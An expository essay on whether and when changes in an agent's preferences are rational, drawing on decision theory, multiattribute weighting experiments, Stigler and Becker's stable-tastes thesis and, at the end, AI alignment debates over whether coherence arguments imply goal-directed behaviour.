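# The Rationality of Preference Change

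## What it means for a preference to change

People's preferences change over their lives. A child who wanted to be a firefighter grows up to prefer tax accounting. Someone who values independence joins the police and slowly takes on their colleagues' respect for conformity. Decision theorists, who study how a rational agent chooses among options, long took the agent's preferences as fixed and worked out what it should do given them. *Preference Change* (Strohmaier and Messerli, 2023) describes how the field has turned in recent years to the changes themselves, and to how an agent should choose when it knows that its preferences may change. Some changes look like sensible responses to a new situation and others look like drift, but it is not obvious what distinguishes them.

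### Preferences at one moment

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, in which an agent ranks one thing against another. An agent that wants water has a preference only if it wants water more than something else, such as grain. The ranking belongs to a particular agent, so it differs from the claim that water is better than grain. Decision theorists usually mean an all-things-considered ranking, which takes account of every aspect the agent cares about. An agent that ranks two options equally is indifferent between them.

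Philosophers often discuss two conditions on preferences, and they contest both. Transitivity requires that someone who prefers Bowie to Britney Spears, and Britney Spears to the Bee Gees, also prefers Bowie to the Bee Gees. Completeness requires that, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent. Hardly anyone has complete preferences over all the films on a streaming service, and we don't usually criticize them for that. Failures of transitivity seem worse, partly because a trader could sell someone with circular preferences a losing series of swaps, known as a money pump. Preferences that meet conditions like these are coherent at a given time.

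A utility function turns a ranking into numbers, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. For example, a farmer who draws on a reservoir can irrigate heavily and harvest 100 tonnes of grain this year, or irrigate sparingly, harvest 70 tonnes and keep 30 more units of water in store. In ordinary years the farmer would give up half a tonne of grain for one more unit of stored water, so the 30 units are worth 15 tonnes. Sparing irrigation then has a utility of 85, compared with 100 for heavy irrigation, so the farmer irrigates heavily. After a drought, the farmer would give up two tonnes for a unit. The same 30 units are now worth 60 tonnes, which raises the utility of sparing irrigation to 130, and the farmer saves water.

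The half tonne and the two tonnes are weights, which express how much one aim counts against another. These weights are local exchange rates, the amounts the farmer would trade for one more unit of another aim, starting from the present position. In other settings, a weight is a scaling constant, which compares a move across the whole range of one aim with a move across the whole range of another. Analysts often give each aim its own utility scale, multiply each utility by its weight and add the results. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, this addition requires the strong assumption that the agent's preferences about one aim are independent of how things stand with the others.

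Most choices also involve risk, and the usual rule is then to maximise expected utility. An option's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. In *Decision Theory*, Thoma considers whether to spend a year living on a boat. The year has a utility of 200 if the boat is seaworthy and 20 if it isn't, while staying at home has a utility of 100 in both cases. If the two cases are equally likely, living on the boat has an expected utility of 110, so it is the better choice under this rule.

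In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed under what conditions an agent's preferences allow such numbers. They considered preferences over lotteries, where a lottery is any assignment of probabilities to outcomes, and imposed four axioms. The first two are that the preferences are complete and transitive. The third, continuity, requires that if the agent ranks A above B and B above C, some lottery between A and C is as good as B. The fourth, independence, requires that an agent that prefers A to B also prefers a lottery with some chance of A to an otherwise identical lottery with B in its place. If an agent meets these axioms, there is a utility function such that the agent prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has higher expected utility. The zero point and unit of the utility scale are arbitrary, as they are on a thermometer.

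This theorem concerns a single preference relation at a single moment. As Thoma observes, expected utility theory rules out certain combinations of preferences but does not prescribe particular ends. If the farmer meets every axiom in April and again in September, the farmer has a utility function for each month, but no axiom connects the two. The functions also lack a common scale, because each has its own arbitrary zero and unit. We can say that the farmer would once have traded half a tonne of grain for a unit of water and would now trade two tonnes, but without some further convention it is meaningless to say that the farmer's utility for water has quadrupled.

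### Three ways to come to favour water

The farmer could have arrived at the new figure of two tonnes by quite different routes.

In one version, the farmer has learned that the drought will probably last. This farmer values stored water only as a means to grain. Each unit kept back will save four tonnes of next year's crop if the year is dry, and nothing if it rains, because the rain will refill the reservoir anyway. Before the drought, the farmer put the chance of a dry year at one in eight, so a unit of water was worth half a tonne on average. A forecast has raised that chance to one in two, so a unit is now worth two tonnes on average.

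In another version, the farmer has no new forecast but has less water. The first 30 units in the reservoir keep the livestock alive, and the farmer has always valued them at two tonnes of grain each. Any units above that go on the garden and are worth half a tonne each. Heavy irrigation used only the garden's water when the reservoir was full, but now that the reservoir is low, it uses water the livestock need. The exchange rate between water and grain has changed, but the farmer still ranks complete outcomes, each with its total of grain and its total of water, as before. *Autonomy for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2021) gives a case with the same form. Someone prefers a rollercoaster to a vintage steam train at twenty, and the train at ninety. Their body has changed, but they have always preferred whatever gives them the most physical pleasure.

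In the last version, the reservoir has refilled and the forecast is the same as before the drought. But after a year of looking at cracked ground, the farmer has come to care about water for its own sake as well as for its uses, and would still want the reservoir full even if the livestock were sold and rain were certain. The extra tonne and a half per unit serves no further aim.

Strohmaier and Messerli distinguish these cases using the terms "derived" and "fundamental" preference. An agent holds a derived preference because of other preferences together with beliefs. A fundamental preference is one that no further preference of the agent justifies. They illustrate the distinction with two lottery tickets. Someone offered a choice between them is more or less indifferent until they learn which ticket is the winner. Their preference between the tickets then changes, but it is a derived preference,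 since they wanted a winning ticket from the start. Similarly, the farmer with the new forecast and the farmer who has run low have each combined an old preference with a new belief, about the weather or about the level of the reservoir. Only the farmer who now values water for its own sake has undergone a fundamental preference change, which Strohmaier and Messerli define as a change in at least one fundamental preference, including the gain or loss of one.

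The cases can't be sorted by whether new information set off the change. Strohmaier and Messerli describe an outgoing person who loses all taste for company after a letter brings news of a loved one's death. The news causes the change but does not justify it in the way that the winning number justifies taking the left-hand ticket, because the person's liking for company did not rest on a belief that the letter corrected. News of a drought could likewise enter into the farmer's calculations or change the goal they serve.

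Some philosophers doubt that there are any fundamental preferences. Richard Bradley, for example, holds that even a preference for chocolate over strawberry ice cream depends on beliefs. Strohmaier and Messerli reply that a preference can be sensitive to beliefs without being justified by another preference. They also argue that if every preference rested on another, the chain of justification would have to be endless or circular. A finite mind cannot store an endless chain, and it is odd to justify preferring philosophy to finance by a preference for thought over money, and then to justify the preference for thought by the preference for philosophy. The argument against circles is weaker, since some philosophers accept that attitudes can support one another. But the distinction the farmers illustrate does not depend on that argument, because someone who rejects fundamental preferences can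 still separate changes that start in an agent's beliefs from changes that start in its desires.

Knowing what someone prefers is not enough to tell whether they prefer it for its own sake or as a means to something else. Two believers may rank all the options in the same order, though one obeys God in order to do good and the other does good in order to obey God. A person can also hold a preference in both ways, like a citizen who values democracy in itself and also thinks it the best defence against corruption.

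### States of mind or summaries of choice

All three versions of the farmer irrigate heavily before the drought and sparingly after it. Whether different things have happened to them depends on what a preference is.

On the mental reading, which Strohmaier and Messerli adopt, a preference is a state of mind that causes choices when conditions allow. On the behavioural reading, a preference is a summary of choices, so "the farmer prefers saving water" means that the farmer saves it when both options are open. The economist Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 to define preference through choice and drop the psychology. Few economists went that far, though some still insist that preferences summarize patterns of choice and do not cause them.

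If a preference is a state of mind, a change of preference is an event in the agent, with a time and causes. It may not show in the agent's behavior, as when the farmer comes to love water in a year with no irrigation to decide on. If a preference is a summary of behavior, whether it has changed depends on how the observer divides up the record. An economist could report one preference before the drought and another after it, or a single pattern of heavy irrigation in normal years and sparing irrigation after droughts. Under the second description, the preference has not changed.

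The behavioural reading can still distinguish the farmers by the choices they would make in other circumstances. If rain were promised, the farmer who feared a long drought would go back to irrigating heavily. The farmer who had run low would do the same if the reservoir were refilled, but the farmer who loves water would not in either case. However, if a preference merely redescribes a choice, citing it doesn't explain why the farmer made that choice. People also have preferences that no choice of theirs could express, such as a preference for winning a certain prize in a lottery, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The mental reading is therefore better for judging whether a change was rational, which depends on why the agent changed. But an economist predicting a district's water use may have good reason to ignore what goes on in farmers' heads.

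Functionalists take a middle position, identifying a preference by its role in evaluating options and producing behaviour, so a machine could have one. On a strictly mental reading, a machine without mental states only behaves as if it had preferences. Other writers doubt that much of a preference exists beforehand to change. Some psychologists hold that people construct their preferences when asked for them, and the philosopher Robert Nozick thought that reasons have no weights until an agent assigns them in deciding. If that is true of the farmer, the two tonnes may reflect a newly assigned weight rather than a change to an existing one.

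### Three questions about a change

A change in preferences is rational if the later preferences stand in an acceptable relation to the earlier ones, given what happened in between. According to an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences*, philosophers in the tradition of David Hume allow criticism of preferences that are inconsistent or derive from false beliefs, but hold that fundamental preferences, which depend on no others, are beyond rational criticism. On this view, the farmer who comes to love water has made no mistake, and neither would a farmer who came to love dust overnight.

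Whether it is rational to bring about a change in preference is a separate question. Bringing it about is an act, and an agent can have excellent reasons for the act that are not reasons for the resulting preference. The philosopher Elijah Millgram imagines a car salesman who makes himself like the useless extras his brand offers, because liking them helps him sell. His success is a reason to acquire the liking, but it does not make the extras more useful. When he loses his job and the dealer offers him a car with all the extras fitted, he remembers how he came to like them and does not act on the preference. Millgram concludes that the preference was never a genuine desire.

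Another problem is how to choose when you expect your preferences to change. Pettigrew describes someone who prefers a life of close friendships and volunteering to life as a parent, but knows that after adopting a child they would prefer being a parent. Decision theorists typically recommend the option that the agent most prefers. This person's present preferences favour not adopting, while the preferences they would have after adopting favour adopting, and the standard theory appears to give no guidance on which to use. Solving this problem would not show whether the change itself is rational, because a person can plan sensibly around a change they regard as foolish, such as wanting to stay on social media for half an hour once they have logged on for five minutes.

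### What a standard of change has to do

Suppose the only requirement on changes in fundamental preferences is that the agent's preferences be coherent at each moment. Then a farmer who loves water after a drought and a farmer who wakes up loving dust both meet it. Strohmaier and Messerli believe that fundamental preferences do change, but they warn that it is "all too easy" to postulate such a change whenever an agent's behaviour is puzzling.

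The axioms rule out little on their own, because whoever applies them also decides how finely to describe the outcomes. Thoma shows this with an agent who prefers b to a, c to b, and a to c. If the a at the start and the a at the end count as two different outcomes, the preferences are no longer cyclic. Similarly, if a unit of water before a drought and a unit after it count as different goods, no reversal in the farmer's preferences violates the axioms. Several philosophers have concluded that the axioms need a further principle. John Broome proposes counting two outcomes as different only if it is not irrational to prefer one to the other, which requires a prior judgement about what it is rational to care about.

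The opposite policy is that fundamental preferences never rationally change, so every apparent change is either a response to information or an error. This again treats the farmer who loves water and the farmer who loves dust alike, except that now both fail. If coherence over time is to mean anything, it must be a relation between earlier and later preferences that some possible changes have and others lack. A theory that permits every change, or forbids every change, cannot distinguish coherent changes from arbitrary ones.

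## Changes of weight that a stable utility function requires

Changes in how an agent weighs its aims are easiest to defend when they follow from an unchanged utility function. How the agent trades one aim against another depends on its tastes, how much it already has, what it believes and the state of the world. When its circumstances or beliefs change, an agent with fixed tastes often has to weigh its aims differently to remain rational.

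### Scarcity

Suppose a farmer's utility is ln(crop) + ln(water), with crop in tonnes and water in megalitres (millions of litres). The natural logarithm, ln, rises more and more slowly, so each extra megalitre adds less utility than the one before.

A little more water adds utility at a rate of 1 divided by the amount of water, and a little more crop adds it at a rate of 1 divided by the amount of crop. The farmer's local exchange rate is the ratio of these two rates, which equals crop divided by water. With 100 tonnes and 100 megalitres, a megalitre is worth one tonne. If a drought cuts the water to 25 megalitres, a megalitre is worth four tonnes. These rates are exact only for very small trades. For one whole megalitre, the farmer with 25 would give up at most 3.85 tonnes, because the trade makes water less scarce and crop more scarce.

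The drought does not change how the farmer ranks combinations of crop and water, and a farmer who kept to the old rate of one to one would do worse by that ranking. For example, they would refuse to give up 20 tonnes of crop for 10 megalitres of water, although 80 tonnes with 35 megalitres has a higher utility than 100 tonnes with 25. If the drought had also cut the crop to 25 tonnes, the rate would have stayed at one to one, because under this function it depends only on the ratio of crop to water.

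### Ranges

Decision analysts, who help people choose between options with several attributes, usually use scaling constants, the weights that compare whole ranges. They score each attribute from 0 for the worst level under consideration to 1 for the best, and use weights that add up to one.

For a simpler farmer, a tonne of crop is always worth 1 and a megalitre of water is always worth 2. The options range from 0 to 100 tonnes and from 0 to 50 megalitres. Each range is worth 100, so each attribute has a weight of one half. If a drought rules out anything above 25 megalitres, the range of water is worth only 50, and the weights become two thirds for crop and one third for water, even though a megalitre is still worth two tonnes.

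Here, the farmer would be wrong to keep the weights fixed. Suppose one plan yields 60 tonnes and leaves 10 megalitres, while another yields 30 tonnes and leaves 20. The plans are worth 80 and 70 by the farmer's own values. If the farmer scores them on the new ranges but keeps the old weights, the plans get 0.50 and 0.55, so the worse plan scores higher. With the corrected weights, they get 0.53 and 0.47. Keeping the old weights in effect doubles the value of a megalitre from two tonnes to four.

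Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978), in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives*, derive the general rule. It multiplies each attribute's old weight by the factor by which the attribute's range, measured in utility, has changed, and then rescales all the weights to add up to one. In the farmer's case, water's weight falls from one half to one quarter while crop's stays at one half, and rescaling gives one third for water and two thirds for crop.

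In a drought, the two kinds of weight can move in opposite directions. Return to the farmer with logarithmic utility, and suppose that both crop and water could originally range from 25 to 100. Each range covers a quadrupling, so each scaling constant is one half. The drought then leaves between 12.5 and 25 megalitres. That range covers only a doubling, which is worth half as much on a logarithmic scale, so water's scaling constant falls to one third. Meanwhile, the local exchange rate at the best available position has risen from one tonne per megalitre to four. It is therefore true that the farmer now puts less weight on water, and also true that the farmer now puts more weight on it. (If the drought had lowered the worst case to 5 megalitres, the range would have covered a fivefold difference, and both weights would have risen.)

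### Do people adjust their weights enough?

People who state their weights directly tend to adjust them too little when the range changes, and often don't adjust them at all. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt asked 24 psychology students to evaluate five apartments and five sites for a natural gas plant, each described by six attributes. The students scored the options, weighted the attributes and then repeated the exercise with a different range on one attribute. In the apartment problem, for instance, the worst site had either 15 or 20 break-ins a year. The students were told to take ranges into account. Four could not follow the procedure. The other 20 gave 40 revised weights, of which 48% moved in the right direction and one was correct.

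The required changes in that experiment were small, typically between 0.01 and 0.05, so random error could have hidden some sensitivity. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt therefore ran a much simpler test. They showed students three cars that differed in gas mileage and heaviness, and assigned mileage an importance of 0.667 and heaviness 0.333. They then doubled every car's mileage, which doubled the range and made the correct weights 0.8 and 0.2. They asked 34 students whether the weights should change. Twenty-four said no, and five gave the exact answer. Another group, whose instructions said a change was needed, did worse, perhaps because the wording confused them.

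Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, also found that people adjusted less than the theory requires. The shortfall was greater when people stated ratios of importance directly than when the researchers estimated the weights by regression. Von Nitzsch and Weber measured adjustment with a range sensitivity index, which is 1 for full adjustment and 0 for none. Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, puts their results between 0.17 and 0.75, with a mean of 0.34, and lists the same mean for a 2005 experiment by Gedenk and Sattler. With an index of 0.34, the farmer with 25 megalitres to allocate would lower water's weight from 0.50 to about 0.45 instead of 0.33. The farmer would then act as if a megalitre were worth 3.3 tonnes, and would still choose the worse of the two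 plans above.

How much people's weights respond to ranges depends heavily on how they are asked for them. Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, compared three methods in two experiments. With direct importance weights, people say how important each attribute is. With swing weights, they compare a move from worst to best on one attribute with the same move on another. With trade-off weights, they say how much of one attribute they would give up for more of another. According to Monat's survey, Fischer's index of range sensitivity was 0.12 for direct weights, 0.62 for swing weights and between 0.63 and 0.78 for trade-offs. Fischer argued that the more a task makes people compare values across attributes, the more they take account of ranges. Lin (2013), in *An investigation of the range sensitivity of attribute weight*, found a similar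 pattern with four methods. Swing and trade-off weights responded to ranges more than weights from direct ratios or from the analytic hierarchy process, a popular technique that uses pairwise comparisons.

How much this matters depends on the options. In Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt's first experiment, the students' errors would have changed the best option in only 3 of 40 cases. But Monat gives an example in which even an index of 0.62 is too low. A buyer who gives price 70% of the weight is choosing among three cars whose prices differ by at most $200. Full adjustment would cut the weight of price to 18%, and the best car would win easily. With an index of 0.62, the cheapest car wins narrowly, although its only advantage is price.

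These people may still have had stable preferences. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt suggest that people understand "importance" as a lasting property of an attribute, which they judge against a range of plausible options and not just the ones on offer. Monat agrees, and recommends scoring options on a fixed scale that covers everything the person regards as very good or very bad. If the farmer always scores water from 0 to 50 megalitres, weights of one half remain correct in a drought, because the scores are no longer rescaled to the range that remains. There is some evidence that people think this way. When Monat asked 42 people to rate two restaurants out of ten, 88% said they had compared them with other restaurants they knew. However, von Nitzsch and Weber found that weights based on an intuitive range were no better than weights elicited over other ranges, though Monat objects that they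 did not ask people for the extremes of their own scales.

An agent can also respond to ranges when it shouldn't. Under a stable utility function of this kind, the choice between two fixed options does not depend on which other options are available. Bondi, Csaba and colleagues tested this in *Range Effects in Economic Choice* (2025) by asking 1,603 participants to rank work contracts that they might have to carry out. One contract paid £2.20 for nine counting tasks and another paid £2.70 for twelve. Two more contracts widened either the range of pay or the range of effort. When contracts had only these two attributes, the extra contracts made almost no difference. The nine-task contract was preferred by 47.3% of participants when the range of pay was wide and by 48.1% when the range of effort was wide.

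Bondi and colleagues then added two other kinds of task to every contract. With these added, 30.5% of participants preferred the lighter job when the range of pay was wide, compared with 43.4% when the range of effort was wide. People seemed to give more weight to whichever attribute varied most. A bonus for answering within 30 seconds produced a gap of 9.5 percentage points even when contracts had only two attributes. Each participant saw only one set of contracts, so the experiment shows that some people's rankings depended on the other options but can't identify those people.

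Both kinds of mistake change the value of a given trade. When the range of an attribute shrinks, its scaling constant must fall so that a megalitre is still worth two tonnes. Adding irrelevant contracts to a list must not change the rate at which pay trades off against effort.

### Beliefs

New information can change an agent's exchange rates without any change in what the agent has. The farmer who stores water only to save next year's grain puts the chance of a dry year at one in eight. Suppose forecasters issue a drought warning before 70% of dry years and 10% of wet ones. In 80 typical years, a warning comes before seven of the 10 dry years and seven of the 70 wet ones, so the chance of a dry year after a warning is one in two.

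This calculation uses Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence. It explains why the value of a stored unit of water rises from half a tonne to two tonnes after a warning. If no warning comes, the chance of a dry year drops to one in 22, and the unit is worth only about 0.18 tonnes. The warning changes the expected utility of an act, saving water, but not the utility of any outcome, such as a dry year with the crop saved.

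A change in an agent's beliefs can also change what it pays attention to. *Strategic Attribute Learning* (Benkert, Matysková and Starkov 2025) models how someone divides a limited budget of tests among several uncertain attributes before a decision is made. When the same person runs the tests and makes the decision, they test an attribute more if it matters more or if they are less certain about it. So a farmer who starts measuring the reservoir every week may have become less certain of its level while caring about water exactly as much as before.

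### States of the world

The state of the world can affect how good it is to have something, as well as how likely the agent is to get it. A state-dependent utility function allows for this by taking two inputs, what the agent has and which state the world is in. Suppose that carrying an umbrella has a utility of 10 in rain and −1 in sunshine, while going without has a utility of 0 in both. The agent prefers to carry the umbrella on wet days and leave it at home on dry ones, but the utility function stays the same.

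The same behaviour fits an ordinary utility function if the outcomes are described finely enough. They could be "keeping dry in the rain" and "carrying an umbrella for nothing", each with a fixed utility, instead of just "having an umbrella". Either way, the explanation has content only if the agent ranks the options the same way whenever the same state returns. Someone who takes an umbrella on one wet day and refuses it on the next, with everything else the same, has not acted on this function.

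It can be hard to tell from a choice whether an agent's beliefs or utilities have changed. If someone's willingness to pay for an umbrella doubles, they may have come to think rain is twice as likely, or they may think it as likely as before but mind getting wet twice as much, perhaps because they have caught a cold. Ignoring the nuisance of carrying it in sunshine, the umbrella's expected utility is the probability of rain multiplied by the benefit in rain, so either change would double it. An observer needs other evidence to tell which changed, such as the odds at which the person would bet on rain for a prize that is equally useful in any weather.

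### Direction, size and reversal

The claim that an agent's utility function has stayed the same is useful only if it restricts how the agent's choices can change. If the function is stable, an observer who has inferred it from earlier choices can predict the direction and size of each later change, and can expect the change to reverse if the circumstances do.

The direction in which a weight should change depends on the shape of the utility function. If extra water brings less and less benefit, and crop and water contribute separately to utility, a farmer who loses only water should offer more crop for each megalitre. If water is useful only together with fertiliser, a farmer who runs out of fertiliser will offer less for water, even though water is no more plentiful than before. A change in a surprising direction is therefore evidence against a particular function, but not yet against the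 idea that some function has stayed fixed. However, no fixed function can represent one kind of change. Strohmaier and Messerli count it as a preference change when an agent comes to rank two options that it previously had no ranking for, whereas a function that assigns a number to every option has already ranked them all.

The size of the change is a more demanding test. With logarithmic utility, the farmer who trades crop for water at one to one when holding 100 tonnes and 100 megalitres must, with the same crop, trade at two to one with 50 megalitres and four to one with 25. If the farmer instead offers six tonnes per megalitre when holding 25 megalitres, the logarithmic function is wrong, but a function with more sharply diminishing benefits might still fit. The rate might be the ratio of crop to water raised to some power. A power of about 1.29 gives six tonnes at 25 megalitres and implies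 2.45 tonnes at 50, which a third observation can check. Revealed-preference tests determine whether any stable function could produce a given set of choices, without requiring a guess at its formula.

Reversal is the most intuitive of the three. When the reservoir refills to 100 megalitres and the crop is again 100 tonnes, the logarithmic farmer should return to a ratio of one to one, however long the drought lasted. This holds only if everything else that affects the farmer's choices also returns to what it was, including the farmer's beliefs. Someone who has lived through a drought may expect more droughts and so keep saving water after the reservoir refills.

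Past consumption or experience can have a similar effect. Suppose the farmer's utility is ln(crop) + (1 + S) ln(water), where S is a stock of skill in using water well. The exchange rate is then (1 + S) times crop divided by water. During the drought, the farmer learns to get more out of each megalitre, and S rises from 0 to 0.5. When the reservoir refills, a megalitre is worth 1.5 tonnes, compared with one tonne before the drought. If half of the skill fades each year, the rate falls to 1.25 after one year and about 1.13 after two. If the skill never fades, the rate stays at 1.5. The utility function has not changed, and the crop and reservoir are the same as before the drought, but the rate is higher because S is higher.

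Habit can push the rate the other way. Suppose only water above an accustomed minimum brings benefit, so that utility is ln(crop) + ln(water − habit). A farmer with 100 tonnes of crop and 100 megalitres of water who is used to 20 megalitres values one more megalitre at 1.25 tonnes. When the supply drops to 25 megalitres, the value rises to 20 tonnes, because only 5 megalitres are left above the minimum. As the farmer gets used to the drought and the minimum falls to 5 megalitres, the value falls to 5 tonnes, although the supply has not changed. When the reservoir refills, the value drops to 1.05 tonnes, then returns to 1.25 as the old habit comes back.

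In both examples, an observer who recorded only crop and water would see a preference that changed in the drought and did not change back, but one who also measured skill or habit could predict the later rates from the original function. Skill or habit has to be measured independently of the choices. If an economist may assume a hidden stock of whatever size is needed whenever a change fails to reverse, no observation could contradict the prediction of reversal. This matters for the economists George Stigler and Gary Becker's argument that tastes are stable, which relied on stocks of this kind.

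## Whether every change can be explained by a stable utility function

A hidden stock of skill or habit lets a fixed utility function account for some lasting changes in behaviour. Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, proposed to explain all widespread or persistent behaviour with fixed tastes. They asked economists to assume that people have similar tastes that do not change on a whim, and to look for a difference in prices or incomes whenever behaviour differs. They accepted that nobody could prove this assumption directly and that it did not yet explain some behaviour, so they wanted readers to judge it by its results. They thought that an economist who attributes a change in behaviour to a change in taste has stopped explaining it.

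### Music, heroin and fashion

In the usual theory, a household gets utility from the goods it buys. In Stigler and Becker's version, it gets utility from "commodities" that it produces from purchased goods, time and skill. Nobody sells these commodities, but each has a shadow price, the household's cost of producing one more unit. A shadow price can change while every market price stays the same, for example when someone in the household becomes more skilled.

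The economist Alfred Marshall wrote that hearing good music tends to strengthen a person's taste for it. Stigler and Becker instead treat the commodity as music appreciation, which a listener produces from time and a stock of "music capital". Listening adds to the stock, so each later hour produces more appreciation. The shadow price of appreciation falls and the listener consumes more of it, though their tastes have not changed.

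The listener may not spend more time on music, however. Suppose experience doubles the appreciation they get from an hour of listening, which halves the shadow price of appreciation. If they then consume three times as much appreciation, they listen for 50% more hours. If they consume only 50% more, they listen for 25% fewer hours. Experience therefore increases listening time only when demand for appreciation is elastic, meaning it responds strongly to price.

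Heroin, unlike music, becomes less effective with use. The commodity is euphoria, and consuming it runs down the stock of "euphoric capital" that makes heroin effective. If the stock halves, a dose produces half as much euphoria, so the shadow price of euphoria doubles. A user who then cuts back on euphoria by 20% needs 60% more heroin, while one who cuts back by 60% needs 20% less. Heroin use therefore grows with exposure only if demand for euphoria is inelastic. Stigler and Becker conclude that insensitivity to price causes addiction, rather than resulting from it as is commonly thought. They also infer that a tax would reduce consumption less for a harmful addiction of this kind than for a beneficial one, such as music.

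Stigler and Becker suggest that people buy fashionable goods to produce social distinction, rather than because their tastes are fickle. They write a person's distinction as R = D + h, where D comes from the social environment and h from the person's own efforts. Suppose someone has a distinction of 10, of which 4 comes from the environment and 6 from their own clothes, parties and so on. When the neighbours buy new coats, D falls to 2, and the person must raise h to 8 to stay at 10. They now want a new coat, though they value distinction no more than before. Stigler and Becker expect fashion to concentrate on goods that are visible and don't last long, so there should be more of it in furniture than in housing and none in car pistons. They also expect people to spend more on fashion when everyone's income rises than when only their own does.

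Stigler and Becker treat advertising as a source of beliefs, true or false, about how much of a commodity, such as prestige, a product will yield. An advertisement can lower the shadow price of prestige by convincing people that a piece of jewellery confers more of it.

The accounts of addiction, like those of skill and habit, need separate evidence about the hidden stock. If the amount of a commodity is the input multiplied by the stock, exposure can increase use of the input either because the stock grows and demand is elastic, or because the stock shrinks and demand is inelastic. Stigler and Becker recommend using the elasticity to tell beneficial addictions from harmful ones, so rising use is compatible with almost any elasticity. But if the same dose of heroin produces less euphoria than it used to, the stock has shrunk, and rising use with elastic demand would contradict the account.

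Stigler and Becker also preferred explanations based on prices and incomes because changes in taste can take any form, whereas responses to prices must obey laws. One such law is that people buy less of a good when its price rises and they are compensated for the lost purchasing power. Bhandari (2026), in *Choice at Finite Capacity*, shows that this law needs much weaker assumptions than they supposed. Bhandari models consumers who can process only a limited amount of information and so choose partly at random, with better options more likely. Their average purchases obey the law whatever they value, as long as they have a binding budget. Bhandari traces the idea behind this result to a 1962 paper by Becker. Demand that obeys the law is therefore weak evidence that consumers are maximising a stable utility function.

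Strohmaier and Messerli raise a different objection to the heroin case. Heroin interferes with the nervous system, so if preferences are states of that system, we would expect it to change at least one fundamental preference. Stigler and Becker give no reason to think that the drug alters only the cost of euphoria.

### Describing outcomes more finely

Replacing coats with social distinction is an example of a more general strategy that *Where do preferences come from?!* (Dietrich and List 2010) describes and criticizes. One first describes outcomes in enough detail that the agent can plausibly have fixed preferences over them. Each original option then becomes a lottery over these detailed outcomes, and one explains every apparent change of taste as a change in the probabilities.

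Suppose that wearing a jacket with large shoulder pads has a utility of 10 if people admire it and −5 if they ridicule it. If the chance of admiration was 90% in 1985 and 10% in 1995, the expected utility of wearing the jacket fell from 8.5 to −3.5. The owner throws it away because of what they have learned about other people.

This explains some purchases well, but Dietrich and List doubt that it works in general. If all change comes from learning, agents must revise their probabilities by Bayes's rule, which can never raise a probability from zero. The farmer who came to love water after the drought must then have already been aware of whatever fact about water they later discovered, and have given it a probability above zero.

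Learning also rules out possibilities permanently. A Bayesian can change their mind twice, but only if new evidence arrives each time. Someone who wants company every Friday and solitude every Monday is not learning something new each time their preference changes. A utility function that depends on the day would fit better, but it would no longer explain the change by information.

Dietrich and List's main example is a man fighting an addiction to alcohol. He now prefers not to drink, but he stays out of a bar because he predicts that the wine inside would tempt him and reverse that preference. If he would most like to sit in the bar without drinking, and were certain that his preferences would stay the same, he would go in and order water. A defender of stable preferences can reply that drinking water while resisting wine is a different outcome from drinking water where there is no wine,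 and that the man ranks the first below staying at home.

That reply fits his behaviour, but it makes each outcome depend on the options he turned down. If a bar could stock any of ten drinks, "having water" splits into 512 outcomes, one for each combination of the other nine. Dietrich and List object that the agent must then have beliefs and preferences about vastly more things, which is implausible for a human mind. They prefer a model in which preferences change as different properties of the options become salient.

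In *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change*, Bradley (2009) compares three models. In the first, only the agent's information can change. The second also lets prior beliefs change, and the third also lets fundamental desires change. Bradley argues that the changes in belief needed to keep tastes constant may be as ad hoc as the changes in taste they replace, and no better supported by evidence. Strohmaier and Messerli add that a model with changing preferences is normally more general, since it includes stable preferences as a special case. The advantage of stable preferences would then have to be simplicity, which a model loses once it needs enough hidden commodities.

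The stable explanation could still be right in a particular case. The story about the jacket would gain support if people who didn't know that fashions had changed kept wearing their jackets, and lose support if people threw their jackets away even though everyone they knew still admired the jackets.

### A utility function for any behaviour

If outcomes can be described in unlimited detail, some stable utility function can explain any change in preference. An outcome can be a complete history of everything the agent observes and does, and the function can assign 1 to every history in which the agent always acts as it is disposed to act and 0 to every other history. The agent then maximises expected utility whatever it does. This works for a farmer who irrigates less after a drought and for one who wakes up loving dust, so the existence of such a function doesn't distinguish coherent changes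 from arbitrary ones.

Many researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems act as people intend, had reasoned that advanced AI systems will pursue goals consistently, because agents that violate the axioms of expected utility can lose things they value for nothing. Shah replied in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* that those axioms exclude no behaviour at all. A creature twitching on the ground may be maximising a utility function that favours exactly those twitches. Someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home may have wanted a short trip, so they have not necessarily lost money for nothing. Because some behaviour is harmless and all behaviour maximises some utility function, maximising a utility function does not by itself make a system dangerous.

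Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, accepts that any behaviour could be coherent but denies that this settles what to expect from an agent. Whether an agent is coherent depends on the preferences and beliefs it actually has, not on whether an observer can rationalize its behaviour. Grace imagines an assistant program that buys a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 for less than it had at $5. It might have wanted that exact sequence, but if it really wants a good membership and more money, it has a reason to change how it makes these decisions. Grace expects such corrections to make agents more consistently goal-directed on average. In AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021),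 Grace adds that this pressure may be too weak to matter, since the agent has to notice the conflict, care about the loss and be able to alter its own preferences.

This reply is convincing if preferences are real internal states, and it removes much of the triviality for preferences at one moment. It helps less with changes over time. Grace concedes that an agent that values a red ball at 15 blue ones on Tuesdays and 10 on other days faces no internal pressure to change, because it isn't incoherent. Similarly, a farmer who trades half a tonne of grain for a unit of water one day and two tonnes the next may have no conflicting preferences on either day.

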